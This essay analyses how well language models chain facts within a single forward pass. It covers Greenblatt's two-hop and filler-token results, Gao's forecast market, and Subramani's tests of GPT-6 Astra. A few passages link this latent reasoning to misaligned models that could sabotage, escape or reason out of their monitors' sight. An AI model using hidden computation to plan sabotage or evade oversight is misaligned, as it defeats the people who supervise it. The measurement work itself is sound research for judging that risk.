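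Opus 4.5 also got 99.7% of the single facts right. If its errors are independent, it would get both facts right for 0.997², or 99.4%, of the two-hop questions. Its raw accuracy and latent composability are therefore nearly equal, and missing knowledge explains almost none of its failures.

Greenblatt reports the single-fact check only for Opus 4.5. GPT-4 could probably recall fewer of the facts, especially the more obscure award winners, and this would lower its raw accuracy even if it combined the facts it could recall as well as a newer model does. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro can recall every fact, so its latent composability is 60%. If GPT-4 had the same latent composability, its raw accuracy of 9.7% would mean that, ignoring lucky guesses, it could recall both facts for only 0.097 / 0.60, or 16%, of the questions. That corresponds to recalling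 about 40% of the single facts, which is hard to believe of a model trained on most of the public web and asked about atomic numbers and Nobel laureates.

The same calculation for Opus 4 gives 52% of the questions, or about 72% of the single facts. Such a low figure is also unlikely, given that its successor could recall nearly all of those facts six months later.

Some of the facts changed between generations, which puts GPT-4 at a further disadvantage. The United States reallocated seats in the House of Representatives after the 2020 census, and the new numbers took effect in January 2023. Most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. Three of Greenblatt's ten sample questions use the number of representatives for Colorado, Michigan or Texas, which all gained or lost seats. If GPT-4 had no chance on 30% of the questions, its accuracy on the others would be 9.7 / 0.7, or about 14%,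 which is still less than half of Opus 4's score.

### Scores in order of release

For each model, Greenblatt reports the best result from three versions of the prompt: the plain question, the question repeated five times, and the question followed by a count from 1 to 300. He gives exact two-hop scores for three models in the text of the post and shows the wider range of models in a chart.

| Model | Developer | Release | Two-hop accuracy |
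|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 9.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | November 2024 | very low |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | lower than Opus 4 |

Choosing the best of three results inflates every model's score, because the highest of three noisy measurements tends to be too high. The effect should be a couple of percentage points at most, unless the question set is very small. The choice of prompt matters much more, since without the count Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%.

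The text gives neither the number of two-hop questions nor margins of error. The differences between the three models are so large that this hardly matters. These are the approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for sets of different sizes:

| Number of questions | GPT-4 (9.7%) | Opus 4 (31%) | Gemini 3 Pro (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.8 | ±9.1 | ±9.6 |
| 300 | ±3.3 | ±5.2 | ±5.5 |
| 1,000 | ±1.8 | ±2.9 | ±3.0 |

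Even with only 100 questions, the three ranges would not overlap. But the true margins are probably wider than in the table, because a model is likely to get questions from the same template right or wrong together. If the set had 300 questions from ten templates, 30 from each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as large and the margins about twice as wide. Opus 4 would then lie between roughly 21% and 41% and Gemini 3 Pro between roughly 49% and 71%, so the order would still hold.

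A more serious problem is that the three exact scores come from three companies. The rise from 9.7% to 60% therefore reflects both the passage of time and differences between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in model size, training data and design. The table has only one pair of successive flagship models from the same company, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and the score fell from the first to the second.

### Why Opus 4 beat its successor

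Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six months after Opus 4, is more capable for most purposes. It also answered practically all the single questions about the facts in the set correctly. Its lower two-hop score is therefore good evidence that a new generation can be worse at two-hop questions without any loss of knowledge that single questions can detect.

One commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much to use as Opus 4 and suggested that it may just be a smaller model. Another wondered whether two-hop accuracy correlates with scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be hard for its own models. The two ideas are related because larger models tend to retain more obscure facts.

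Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, and better hardware or more efficient software can also lower prices. Still, the suggestion fits Khandelwal and Pavlick's Llama 3 results, in which the compositionality gap narrowed as models grew. A bigger model has more room to store a fact in several places, and often more layers in which to use it.

Size alone can't explain the scores, because GPT-4 was a very large model by most outside estimates and scored only 9.7%. Something in the training of later models must also have helped. If both matter, two-hop accuracy could rise or fall when a company releases a smaller but better-trained model. Release dates would then be a poor guide to this ability, even while other abilities improved with nearly every release.

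### Better-known facts and award winners

Greenblatt also made an easier set from facts that he expected models to recall more easily. It uses the same kinds of starting fact, except for seats in state legislatures. The second step is always to name either the element with that atomic number or the state with that place in the order of admission. The set leaves out award winners, mottos, birthdays and sums.

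| | Full two-hop set | Better-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 53% |

On these questions, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Opus 4 shrinks from 29 points to one. Opus 4 scores much higher, as expected on easier questions, but Gemini 3 Pro scores lower.

The fall for Gemini 3 Pro may not be real. If both sets had 300 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about four points, so a seven-point fall could be due to chance. Greenblatt also notes that the solved examples in the prompt changed along with the questions, and that Gemini 3 Pro behaved erratically in general, though he doubts that this is the explanation. Assuming 300 questions per set, the 21-point rise for Opus 4 is more than five standard errors and much less likely to be due to chance.

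Gemini 3 Pro's high score on the other questions therefore needs explaining more than its low score on the easy ones. If questions of the easier kind make up between 10% and 30% of the full set, and each model does as well on them there as in the separate test, then Opus 4 scored between 22% and 29% on the remaining questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 61% and 63%. Nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's lead comes from these questions.

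Most of the questions seem to involve awards. Seven of the ten sample questions have an award winner as the final or intermediate answer. Greenblatt's best guess, made with low confidence, is that Gemini 3 Pro has a large advantage in "saliently knowing" facts about award winners.

The word "saliently" matters because Opus 4.5 could name nearly all the winners when asked directly, and Opus 4 probably could too, so the difference can't simply be whether a model knows them. A direct question gives the model the year from the start, but in a two-hop question the model gets the year only partway through its layers, and by then it can't retrieve a winner stored only in the early ones. Two models with the same score on single facts could therefore differ greatly in how many of those facts they can use as a second step.

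The three-hop questions that Greenblatt lists give this idea some support. He printed ten that Gemini 3 Pro got right and ten that it got wrong, and he saw no strong pattern in them. Sorting them by how they refer to awards does suggest one:

| Type of three-hop question | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Award winner, identified by year | 8 | 1 |
| Award winner, identified by number of the ceremony | 0 | 4 |
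| Fact about a US state as the answer | 2 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro did well when the question identified an Oscar or Nobel winner by year, but failed all four times when the question gave the number of the Academy Awards ceremony instead. Lists of winners by year are more common on the web than lists by ceremony number. A model that had become better at chaining facts in general should have improved on both kinds of question. The sample is tiny, and the pattern appeared only after the questions were sorted, so it needs a fresh test. Still, it fits Greenblatt's guess better than it fits a general improvement.

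On states and elements, Gemini 3 Pro was no better than a model from six months earlier, and its lead on the full set may come mostly from recalling award winners more easily. It is unclear whether the earlier rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4 has a similar cause, because the post gives no result for GPT-4 on the better-known facts.

### Sums and numbered lists

Six of the ten sample questions require the model to add a number to 1900 before it looks up an award. Greenblatt does not count this as a hop. For a number below 100, the addition is easy because it only requires writing two digits after "19", but the model still has to do it between the two lookups.

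Better arithmetic could therefore account for some of the progress, though probably not much of it for the newest models. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got more than 85% right when Greenblatt asked them to add two recalled numbers, and Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well on the full set as on the questions without sums. Opus 4's weaker results on the full set could come from the sums, the award winners or both. Asking for the winner in "1900 + 30" would separate the two causes, since that question has the sum but only one fact to recall.

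GPT-4 might have had more trouble with the addition. If award questions that required adding to 1900 made up 60% of the set and GPT-4 failed all of them, its overall score of 9.7% would mean it answered about 24% of the remaining questions correctly. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a breakdown by template could change how we interpret the oldest model's score more than the others'.

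The templates are also narrow, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Whenever the bridge entity is a number, the second step is to find an entry in a numbered list, such as the periodic table or the list of Nobel laureates. These lists appear in a fixed order on thousands of web pages, so a model can largely memorize them. The set has no questions like the one about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, in which both steps lead from one named entity to another through an ordinary relation. A model that improved from 10% to 60% on numbered lists might have improved much more or much less on questions about spouses and record labels.

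In another way, the questions are harder than most reasoning outside a test. A reader asked Greenblatt what dangerous behaviour would require a model to combine facts it had never seen together. He replied that a misaligned model looking for a chance to sabotage or escape probably wouldn't have the relevant information in its prompt, but the facts it needed would be much more closely associated than those in his questions. Balesni and colleagues, by contrast, thought such facts might well be in the prompt. On either view, a score of 60% on unrelated facts doesn't directly measure a model's ability to plan in secret.

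### Whether Gemini 3 Pro was reasoning out of sight

Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to work around it. He accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and prefilled each reply. He put 20 solved examples in the prompt, which made the model much less likely to reason, and capped the output at 20 tokens. He counted a reply as wrong if it included any reasoning. He treated Gemini 2.5 Pro the same way.

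Gemini 3 Pro may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter passing the reasoning on. Greenblatt estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that something like this had led him to significantly overestimate the model.

The cap on output may not prevent written reasoning, because a model can turn a two-hop question into two single-fact questions by writing one number, which takes very few tokens. However, Greenblatt found that raising the cap made no substantial difference, which suggests that the model was not using the extra room to reason.

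His results on longer chains are more convincing. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro was really no better than Opus 4, at 31%, and owed its lead to hidden reasoning on a share h of the questions, which it then got right 97% of the time. To reach 60%,

0.97h + 0.31 × (1 − h) = 0.60, so h ≈ 0.44

To explain the model's lead, hidden reasoning would have had to occur on 44% of the two-hop questions. If the model had also reasoned on 44% of the four-hop questions and got 95% of those right, it would have scored above 40% on the four-hop set. It scored at or near chance, as did every other model. Hidden reasoning could still explain the lead if it happened on two-hop questions and almost never on four-hop ones, but a model has more reason to think before answering a harder question.

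The workaround could also have understated Gemini 3 Pro's ability. Google didn't train the model to answer this way, and Greenblatt warns that such an unusual set-up might lower its performance. Counting replies that contain reasoning as wrong also lowers the score. If 5% of the replies had contained reasoning, for example, accuracy on the rest would have been about 63%.

Even without Gemini 3 Pro, the results show a threefold rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4. The workaround wasn't necessary for either model, because GPT-4 has no separate reasoning mode and users can turn off Opus 4's.

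### Later models

Greenblatt's series ends with models from late 2025. *Single Forward Pass Evals on Fable, Opus 5, and GPT-5.6-Sol*, a post from August 2026, cites his post and, judging by its title, tests three newer models under a similar restriction. Its scores would extend his series only if the questions, prompts and scoring are the same.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new hand-written prompts, many with longer chains. It shows a large difference between the two OpenAI models, but because the prompts are different, their results can't be compared with GPT-4's 9.7% or Gemini 3 Pro's 60%.

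Rerunning the test would be fairly simple, since Greenblatt published the code that generates the questions. The set could also still show improvement, since its ceiling is about 97%. Later models may have trained on similar questions because the code is public, but the templates allow a great many combinations, and researchers could draw new ones. They would learn the most by also testing each model on the single facts and by reporting awards separately from states and elements. If GPT-6 Astra were far ahead of Opus 4 on states and elements too, a better memory for award winners could not explain that lead.

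## How filler tokens and repeated questions change the measured gain

In Greenblatt's two-hop test, inserting a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question works about as well. Accuracy rises smoothly with more numbers or more copies of the question, up to 20 copies in some models. Older models seem unable to use either kind of added text, so the measured gap between model generations depends on the prompt.

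### How text without content can help

A transformer computes an internal state for every token of the prompt, including the filler, at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets it use the states of earlier tokens, but not later ones, when computing each token's state. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, pointed out that the model can therefore process the question at the filler positions and use the results at the position that produces the answer. Filler at the start of the prompt couldn't help in this way, because it comes before the question.

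Suppose that a model with 60 layers is answering the *Imagine* question and has identified John Lennon by layer 20, at the last word of the question. A later filler token can read this from layer 21 onwards and look up Lennon's spouse at, say, layer 30. The answer position then reads "Yoko Ono" from the filler token, without Lennon's name ever appearing in the text.

Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute on, but no more layers. At layer 10, a filler token can read only what earlier tokens have computed by about that layer. If the model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only at layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon until a later layer, the filler token can't look up the spouse, and neither could the answer position. Greenblatt makes the same point in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, and this limit is consistent with his finding that every model stayed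 at or near chance on four-hop questions.

He also put the facts in Opus 4.5's prompt, as tables of every possible value for each step. When the question and tables were repeated, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. A model can read a table in the prompt at many layers, so the order in which it stores facts no longer matters. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in recalling facts from memory at the right layer.

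It is not obvious why filler helps with steps that must happen in sequence if it adds no layers. Another reader of Redwood Research's blog raised this problem and offered two guesses. Repetition might make the task more prominent to the model, or the model might make many unreliable attempts in parallel and take a kind of majority vote. If each attempt had a 20% chance of producing the right answer and a 1% chance of producing each of 80 wrong ones, a single attempt would usually fail, but 100 attempts would produce the right answer about 20 times and each wrong one about once. Real attempts would be far less independent because every position uses the same stored facts, so a vote couldn't help with a question whose second fact is missing from the later layers.

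Repeating the question also helps because, in the first copy, the model processes "spouse" before it has seen "*Imagine*". When it processes "spouse" in the second copy, it can use its internal states from the whole first copy.

### Which models gained

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports that in early tests, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with unrelated text before the answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that transformers can be trained to use filler on certain tasks, and warned that larger models might not share the limits of those available at the time.

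Greenblatt's earlier study tested a range of models on 907 mostly easy competition problems in mathematics, again with no written reasoning. These are some of the results, in order of release:

| Model | Plain problem | Count to 300 | Problem given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | not tested | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
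| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |

Opus 3, from early 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain. Release date is a poor predictor of the gain, since GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025 and gained nothing. A model's score without filler or repeats doesn't determine the gain either, since Opus 3 and GPT-4o started with the same score and only Opus 3 improved. Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, while their use of filler improves more gradually.

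The gain doesn't seem to come from the wording of the prompt. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the numbers labeled "distractor tokens" in the prompt and 50.4% with no explanation of them. With filler announced in the prompt but left out, it scored 45.8%, almost the same as on the plain problem. Rows of dots and 300 words of dummy Latin worked about as well as the numbers.

Other models are more sensitive to the kind of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication problems when the prompt had no solved examples, but raised it when there were ten. Counting, which helped Claude Opus 4.5 the most, had no effect on Qwen3-235B in the ten-example prompts. A model that gains nothing from one kind of filler may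 still gain from another, so GPT-4's flat results don't prove that no filler could help it.

### What filler does to the trend

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 gained the same number of points on the two-hop questions, but this doesn't mean that filler left the comparison between them unchanged:

| | Plain question | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro's lead | 29 points | 29 points |
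| Correct answers, Gemini 3 Pro ÷ Opus 4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Wrong answers, Opus 4 ÷ Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Opus 4 by the same number of percentage points with and without filler tokens. But filler makes the lead look smaller as a ratio of correct answers, because Gemini 3 Pro gives 2.7 times as many as Opus 4 without filler and 1.9 times as many with it. Filler makes the lead look larger as a ratio of errors, because Opus 4 makes 1.5 times as many as Gemini 3 Pro without filler and 1.7 times as many with it. Whether two-hop ability "doubled" or "nearly tripled" between these models therefore depends partly on whether the prompt included filler.

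The comparison with GPT-4 changes much more. GPT-4's best result from any of Greenblatt's three prompts was 9.7%, so it scored at most 9.7% on plain questions. If it scored exactly 9.7%, Opus 4 leads by 7.3 points on plain questions and by 21.3 points when each model gets its best prompt. About two-thirds of the measured rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4 would then come from Opus 4's ability to use filler. If GPT-4 scored only 7% on plain questions, the share would be just over half.

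That ability is a real difference between the models, and it should count when measuring the most a model can do without written reasoning. The plain score is a better measure of how often a model will answer an ordinary two-hop question correctly, and it probably improved much less up to Opus 4.

### Choosing the best prompt for each model

Greenblatt's other set of mathematics problems, made of generated arithmetic, shows how the choice of prompt can widen or narrow a gap. The table gives the second model's lead over the first, in percentage points:

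| Models compared | Plain problem | Count to 100 | Problem given ten times | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 9.3 | 12.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 6.4 | −26.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Repeating the question helped GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.1, so using the best prompt for each model nearly doubles GPT-5.2's lead. Both Sonnet models improved, but the older one improved more, so the newer one's lead shrinks.

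Using the same prompt for every model can still give a misleading comparison. When the filler was a count to 100, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these arithmetic problems fell from 53.2% to 31.8%, which would put it far behind Opus 4.5. It may have become worse at arithmetic, broken the rules of the test more often, or both. On the two-hop questions, some amounts of filler made the Gemini models much more likely to return written reasoning, which Greenblatt counted as a wrong answer. Similarly, Baherwani and colleagues found that the newer Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to nearly zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because it wrote long answers instead of short ones.

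The gain from repeating a question also depends on what else the prompt contains, such as solved examples. On questions that asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, five repeats raised Opus 4.5's score from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt had no examples. With ten examples and five repeats, it scored 85.7%, only one point higher. Two studies could therefore report very different gains for the same model. Reporting each model's plain score alongside its best score would let readers separate the two sources of improvement.

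### Looking inside models that use filler

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) examined the internal states of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they used filler tokens. One of the four tasks was a two-hop question that ends in spelling, such as naming the last letter of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. The bridge entity is the city. The other three tasks were adding a given number to a recalled numerical fact, adding two recalled atomic numbers, and solving a short chain of equations from the prompt.

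| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop letter question | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| One fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added together | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Filler before the question gave no gain, as the reader of Redwood's blog had predicted. With filler, DeepSeek V3 had barely improved in Greenblatt's mathematics tests, but here its accuracy on the equations nearly doubled, so whether a model can use filler evidently depends a lot on the task.

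The researchers measured DeepSeek V3's attention on the task with one recalled fact. Without filler, the answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, and the dots received 13% when there were ten of them and 18% when there were 100. The dots attended to the question, so much of the information now reached the answer through them.

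The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens to translate the states at the filler positions into the words they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 answered a two-hop letter question correctly, the name of the bridge entity, a city or chemical element, was among the top two words 67% of the time, compared with 62% for Kimi K2. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 50 strongest candidates without the question, and its first two guesses included the right name in 93% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 90% for Kimi K2. Across all four tasks, its success rate was between 82% and 94%. When it received the list from a different question, it was right only about 1% of the time, so it wasn't just guessing common names.

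Finding the bridge entity in the filler doesn't prove that the model used it. To test whether filler affects the answer, Brauer and colleagues took the stored states of the filler tokens from one question, the donor, and inserted them into another. They did this for 500 pairs of additions with the same given number but different recalled facts. With 100 dots, the donor question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations it rose from 236th to 15th, but the model gave it in only 6% of cases. The filler clearly affects the answer, although the model still draws on other information. The researchers report no such test for the two-hop letter questions, so the evidence that the model uses the bridge entity in the filler is less direct.

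Without filler, the intermediate values for the equations appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. This is what one would expect if filler adds room to compute but no extra layers.

But the gain doesn't always come from work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, and the model still improved on multiplication problems given without solved examples. The extra tokens may have helped by changing how the model spread its attention or by moving the answer to a later position. They did not try this with two-hop questions, and outsiders can't inspect the internal states of Gemini 3 Pro or Opus 4. So it is plausible but unproven that the 14 points those models gained come from better lookups of the second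 fact.

### Does a score with filler count as a single forward pass?

One reader of Greenblatt's two-hop post at first took 60% to be Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in a single forward pass, because the post mentions the 300 filler numbers only later. Greenblatt replied that it was a single forward pass in the usual sense of the term, with some fixed, irrelevant tokens added. He also said that the model doesn't do much worse without them. He led with the higher figure because he thought it was more relevant to the risk from misaligned models, which will usually have some tokens available for hidden reasoning.

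He is right that the model uses a single forward pass. It writes nothing between the question and the answer, so it can process the whole prompt in one pass through its layers. But the reader had reason to be surprised, since adding 300 numbers to a 20-token question gives the model at least 16 times as many positions to work with. A single pass limits how many steps can follow one another, but the total amount of computation still grows with the length of the prompt.

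Greenblatt's argument about risk also assumes that models can use ordinary text the way they use filler. The dummy Latin result gives this some support, but a model has to process the meaning of ordinary text, which may leave less capacity for other computation. Baherwani and colleagues did not test natural reasoning text as filler, but they suggest it as a next step.

The term no longer applies when a model writes the filler itself, because each new token takes another pass. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model with its written reasoning suppressed, to produce its own filler, and it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25. But the limit on sequential steps remains if the model writes the same dots for every question, because those dots can't carry John Lennon's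 name back to the first layer as a written chain of thought would.

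## Single questions and small hand-written sets, from a 2023 forecast to GPT-6 Astra

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He opened a market on the prediction at Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The market, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* (2023), was on whether, by 2026, a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died.

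The clearest published evidence on how GPT-6 Astra chains facts from memory is a set of 24 hand-written prompts. Results from one question, or a couple of dozen, are much easier to collect and to misread than a benchmark score.

### The conditions of Gao's forecast

To count, a model had to answer in effectively a single forward pass. It could restate the question, but writing out the two numbers as a sum would disqualify it. It had to be recognisably a transformer, and it could not have been trained on this question or a collection of similar ones. The prompt couldn't include solved examples of such questions, although Gao allowed other kinds of prompt engineering. The model had to give the right answer at temperature 0, where it always picks its most probable next token. Gao also reserved the right to switch to a similar question if he suspected that a model had memorised this one.

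In the comments he described a higher standard, which was close to 99% accuracy on simple sums of this kind, or about the accuracy expected from the model's knowledge of the facts and its arithmetic. He would accept 96% where 98% was expected, but 70% would mean that "something is wrong".

The early claims of success show why Gao wanted more than one right answer. A trader reported that Google's Gemini gave the same answer in every draft and could also do the sum for gold and Einstein. After about three tries, Gao found an equally easy sum that Gemini got badly wrong, and he posted it in reply. Another trader wrote that GPT-5.1 Instant could answer the uranium question, and was asked for evidence that the model had not done some brief hidden reasoning.

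### How the forecast turned out

Greenblatt settled the literal question late in 2025. He reported in the comments that Claude Opus 4.5 had answered correctly 128 times out of 128, and bet 4,000 units of play money on "yes". He later reported the same score for Gemini 3 Pro. He sampled at temperature 1, where each token is chosen partly at random, so 128 correct answers are stronger evidence than the single answer Gao's rules required.

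Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also got it right every time, but only when given either ten solved examples or five copies of the question. Gao's rules exclude the examples but apparently not the copies. If so, a model from May 2025 had already met the conditions.

Gao's second, harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got this right about 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% of the time without them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts. A model that gives an answer 80% of the time at temperature 1 would almost certainly give it at temperature 0, but the same isn't true at 20%. The result therefore depends on whether filler tokens are allowed, which Gao's conditions don't mention. Greenblatt thought both markets should resolve to "yes".

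On 16 December 2025, about two weeks before the deadline, traders gave the uranium question a 90% chance of resolving yes. But one of Gao's two markets was still open in September 2026, at 68%. That figure may be for the harder question. If it is for the uranium question, traders had probably become less sure that Gao would accept the evidence, since nobody had shown that the models couldn't do the sum.

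### From one question to 300

To see whether the uranium question was typical, Greenblatt generated sets of similar questions, apparently 300 of each kind. Questions in one set ask for the sum of two numbers, such as a person's age at death and the atomic number of an element. Questions in the other ask for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
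| Gao's sum | 128 of 128 | 128 of 128 |
| Set of similar sums | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gao's harder question | 0 of 128 | about 80% |
| Set of sums turned into elements | 7.3% | 36.0% |

For both sets, the prompts for Opus 4.5 repeated each question five times, while those for Gemini 3 Pro gave it once, followed by a count to 300. Both models' prompts also included solved examples, so the results do not meet Gao's conditions exactly.

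Gao's questions were easier than the average in their sets, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. Greenblatt pointed out that the number of faces on a cube is particularly small and easy. One trader asked whether the lower score on similar sums meant that the uranium question had leaked into the training data. Greenblatt didn't think so, because some questions in any set happen to be harder than others. He added that models like this tend to give nearly the same answer every time, so the success rate on one question "just isn't that interesting".

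He is right, and the point applies to every test that repeats the same question. Suppose a model always answers the same 36% of the questions in a set correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Someone who picks one question from the set and asks it 128 times will measure an accuracy of either 0% or 100%.

The wider sets also make the outcome of Gao's forecast less clear. If Opus 4.5 recalls the facts in the sums as accurately as it recalled those in Greenblatt's two-hop test, and adds perfectly, it should get about 99% of the sums right. It scored more than 13 percentage points lower. So it meets the test in Gao's market rules but not the standard he described in the comments.

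### Why a sum is easier than a chain

Gao's uranium question requires two facts, but it is not a two-hop question, because the model can recall how long Euler lived without knowing anything about uranium. It can recall both facts at the same time, even at different words of the question, and then add them.

Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the layers at which a model can recall the two facts. For a two-hop question, the model needs

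ℓ₂ > ℓ₁

For a sum, the addition can begin at any layer after

max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂)

The model can recall the two facts in either order, as long as enough layers remain to add the numbers. If it recalls one number at layer 20 and the other at layer 10, it can still add them at layer 25. Order matters again in Gao's harder question, because the model then has to look up an element above layer 25.

Greenblatt's two sets show how much this last lookup costs. If each model gets the sums right equally often in both sets, the share of correct sums that it also turns into the right element is about

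36.0 / 89.0 = 40% for Gemini 3 Pro

7.3 / 85.7 = 9% for Claude Opus 4.5

These shares are rough because the harder set leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts and some correct answers may be guesses. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro was right almost five times as often as the other model on sums turned into elements, while the 3.3-point difference on sums could easily be chance with 300 questions in each set. Comparing the two models on sums alone would have missed nearly all of the difference between them.

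The same is true among one company's models. In an early run with ten solved examples and five copies of each question, Opus 4.5 got 87% of the sums right, Opus 4 got 85% and Sonnet 4 got 77%. The two Opus models scored nearly the same on sums, but Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5 on two-hop questions.

Greenblatt also tried longer sums, of up to ten recalled facts. Models were better at these than at following a chain of the same number of facts, but by less than he had expected, perhaps because holding and adding many numbers at once is also difficult.

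So the failure of Gao's forecast is good evidence that models learned to recall two facts and combine them without writing anything down, but much weaker evidence about chains. Neither set has a score for GPT-4, so we can't compare these results with the models that existed when Gao made the forecast.

### Subramani's 24 prompts

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics without written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute estimated the model's time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that leaked problems might have inflated the estimate. Rohan Subramani also suspected a leak, so in September 2026 he checked this surprising result by writing new factual questions and running them on both models. He published the work as *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*.

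Each prompt began with an instruction not to reason and to give the final answer as the first token. Subramani ran 22 of the prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times, for 540 samples per model. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

These are the scores on six of them. The last four rows are versions of the same question, and each version adds one more step at the beginning.

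| Question, in shortened form | Samples per model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used for sake | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| The same, but with the grain identified through a flag, its country and the national drink | 20 | 100% | 5% |
| Element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after | 20 | 100% | 30% |
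| The same, but with Belgrade described as the last capital down the Danube | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 20% | 0% |

The four versions of the airport question are the most informative, because the final steps stay the same while the chain grows. Astra's score fell from 100% on the shortest version to 70%, then 62%, then 20% on the longest. The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the drop from 62% to 20% is too large for that.

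That last version adds Einstein's birthplace, which is better known than anything else in the chain. Astra surely knows it, since it knows far more obscure things. Adding it should therefore matter much more if the model is running out of layers for the remaining lookups than if the problem is missing knowledge.

The two questions about the physicist don't fit this pattern. The longer version adds several lookups, but Astra got both right every time and Sol got both wrong nearly every time, so the length of the chain can't explain the difference between the models here. Sol probably has trouble with the last step, matching three letters of a word with the beginning of a name. Because a token often contains several letters, a model has to recall how a word is spelled much as it recalls a fact.

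Subramani also tried a substitution cipher, which both models failed in all 20 attempts.

### What 20 correct answers out of 20 support

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it will be right 20 times in a row with probability p²⁰. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83

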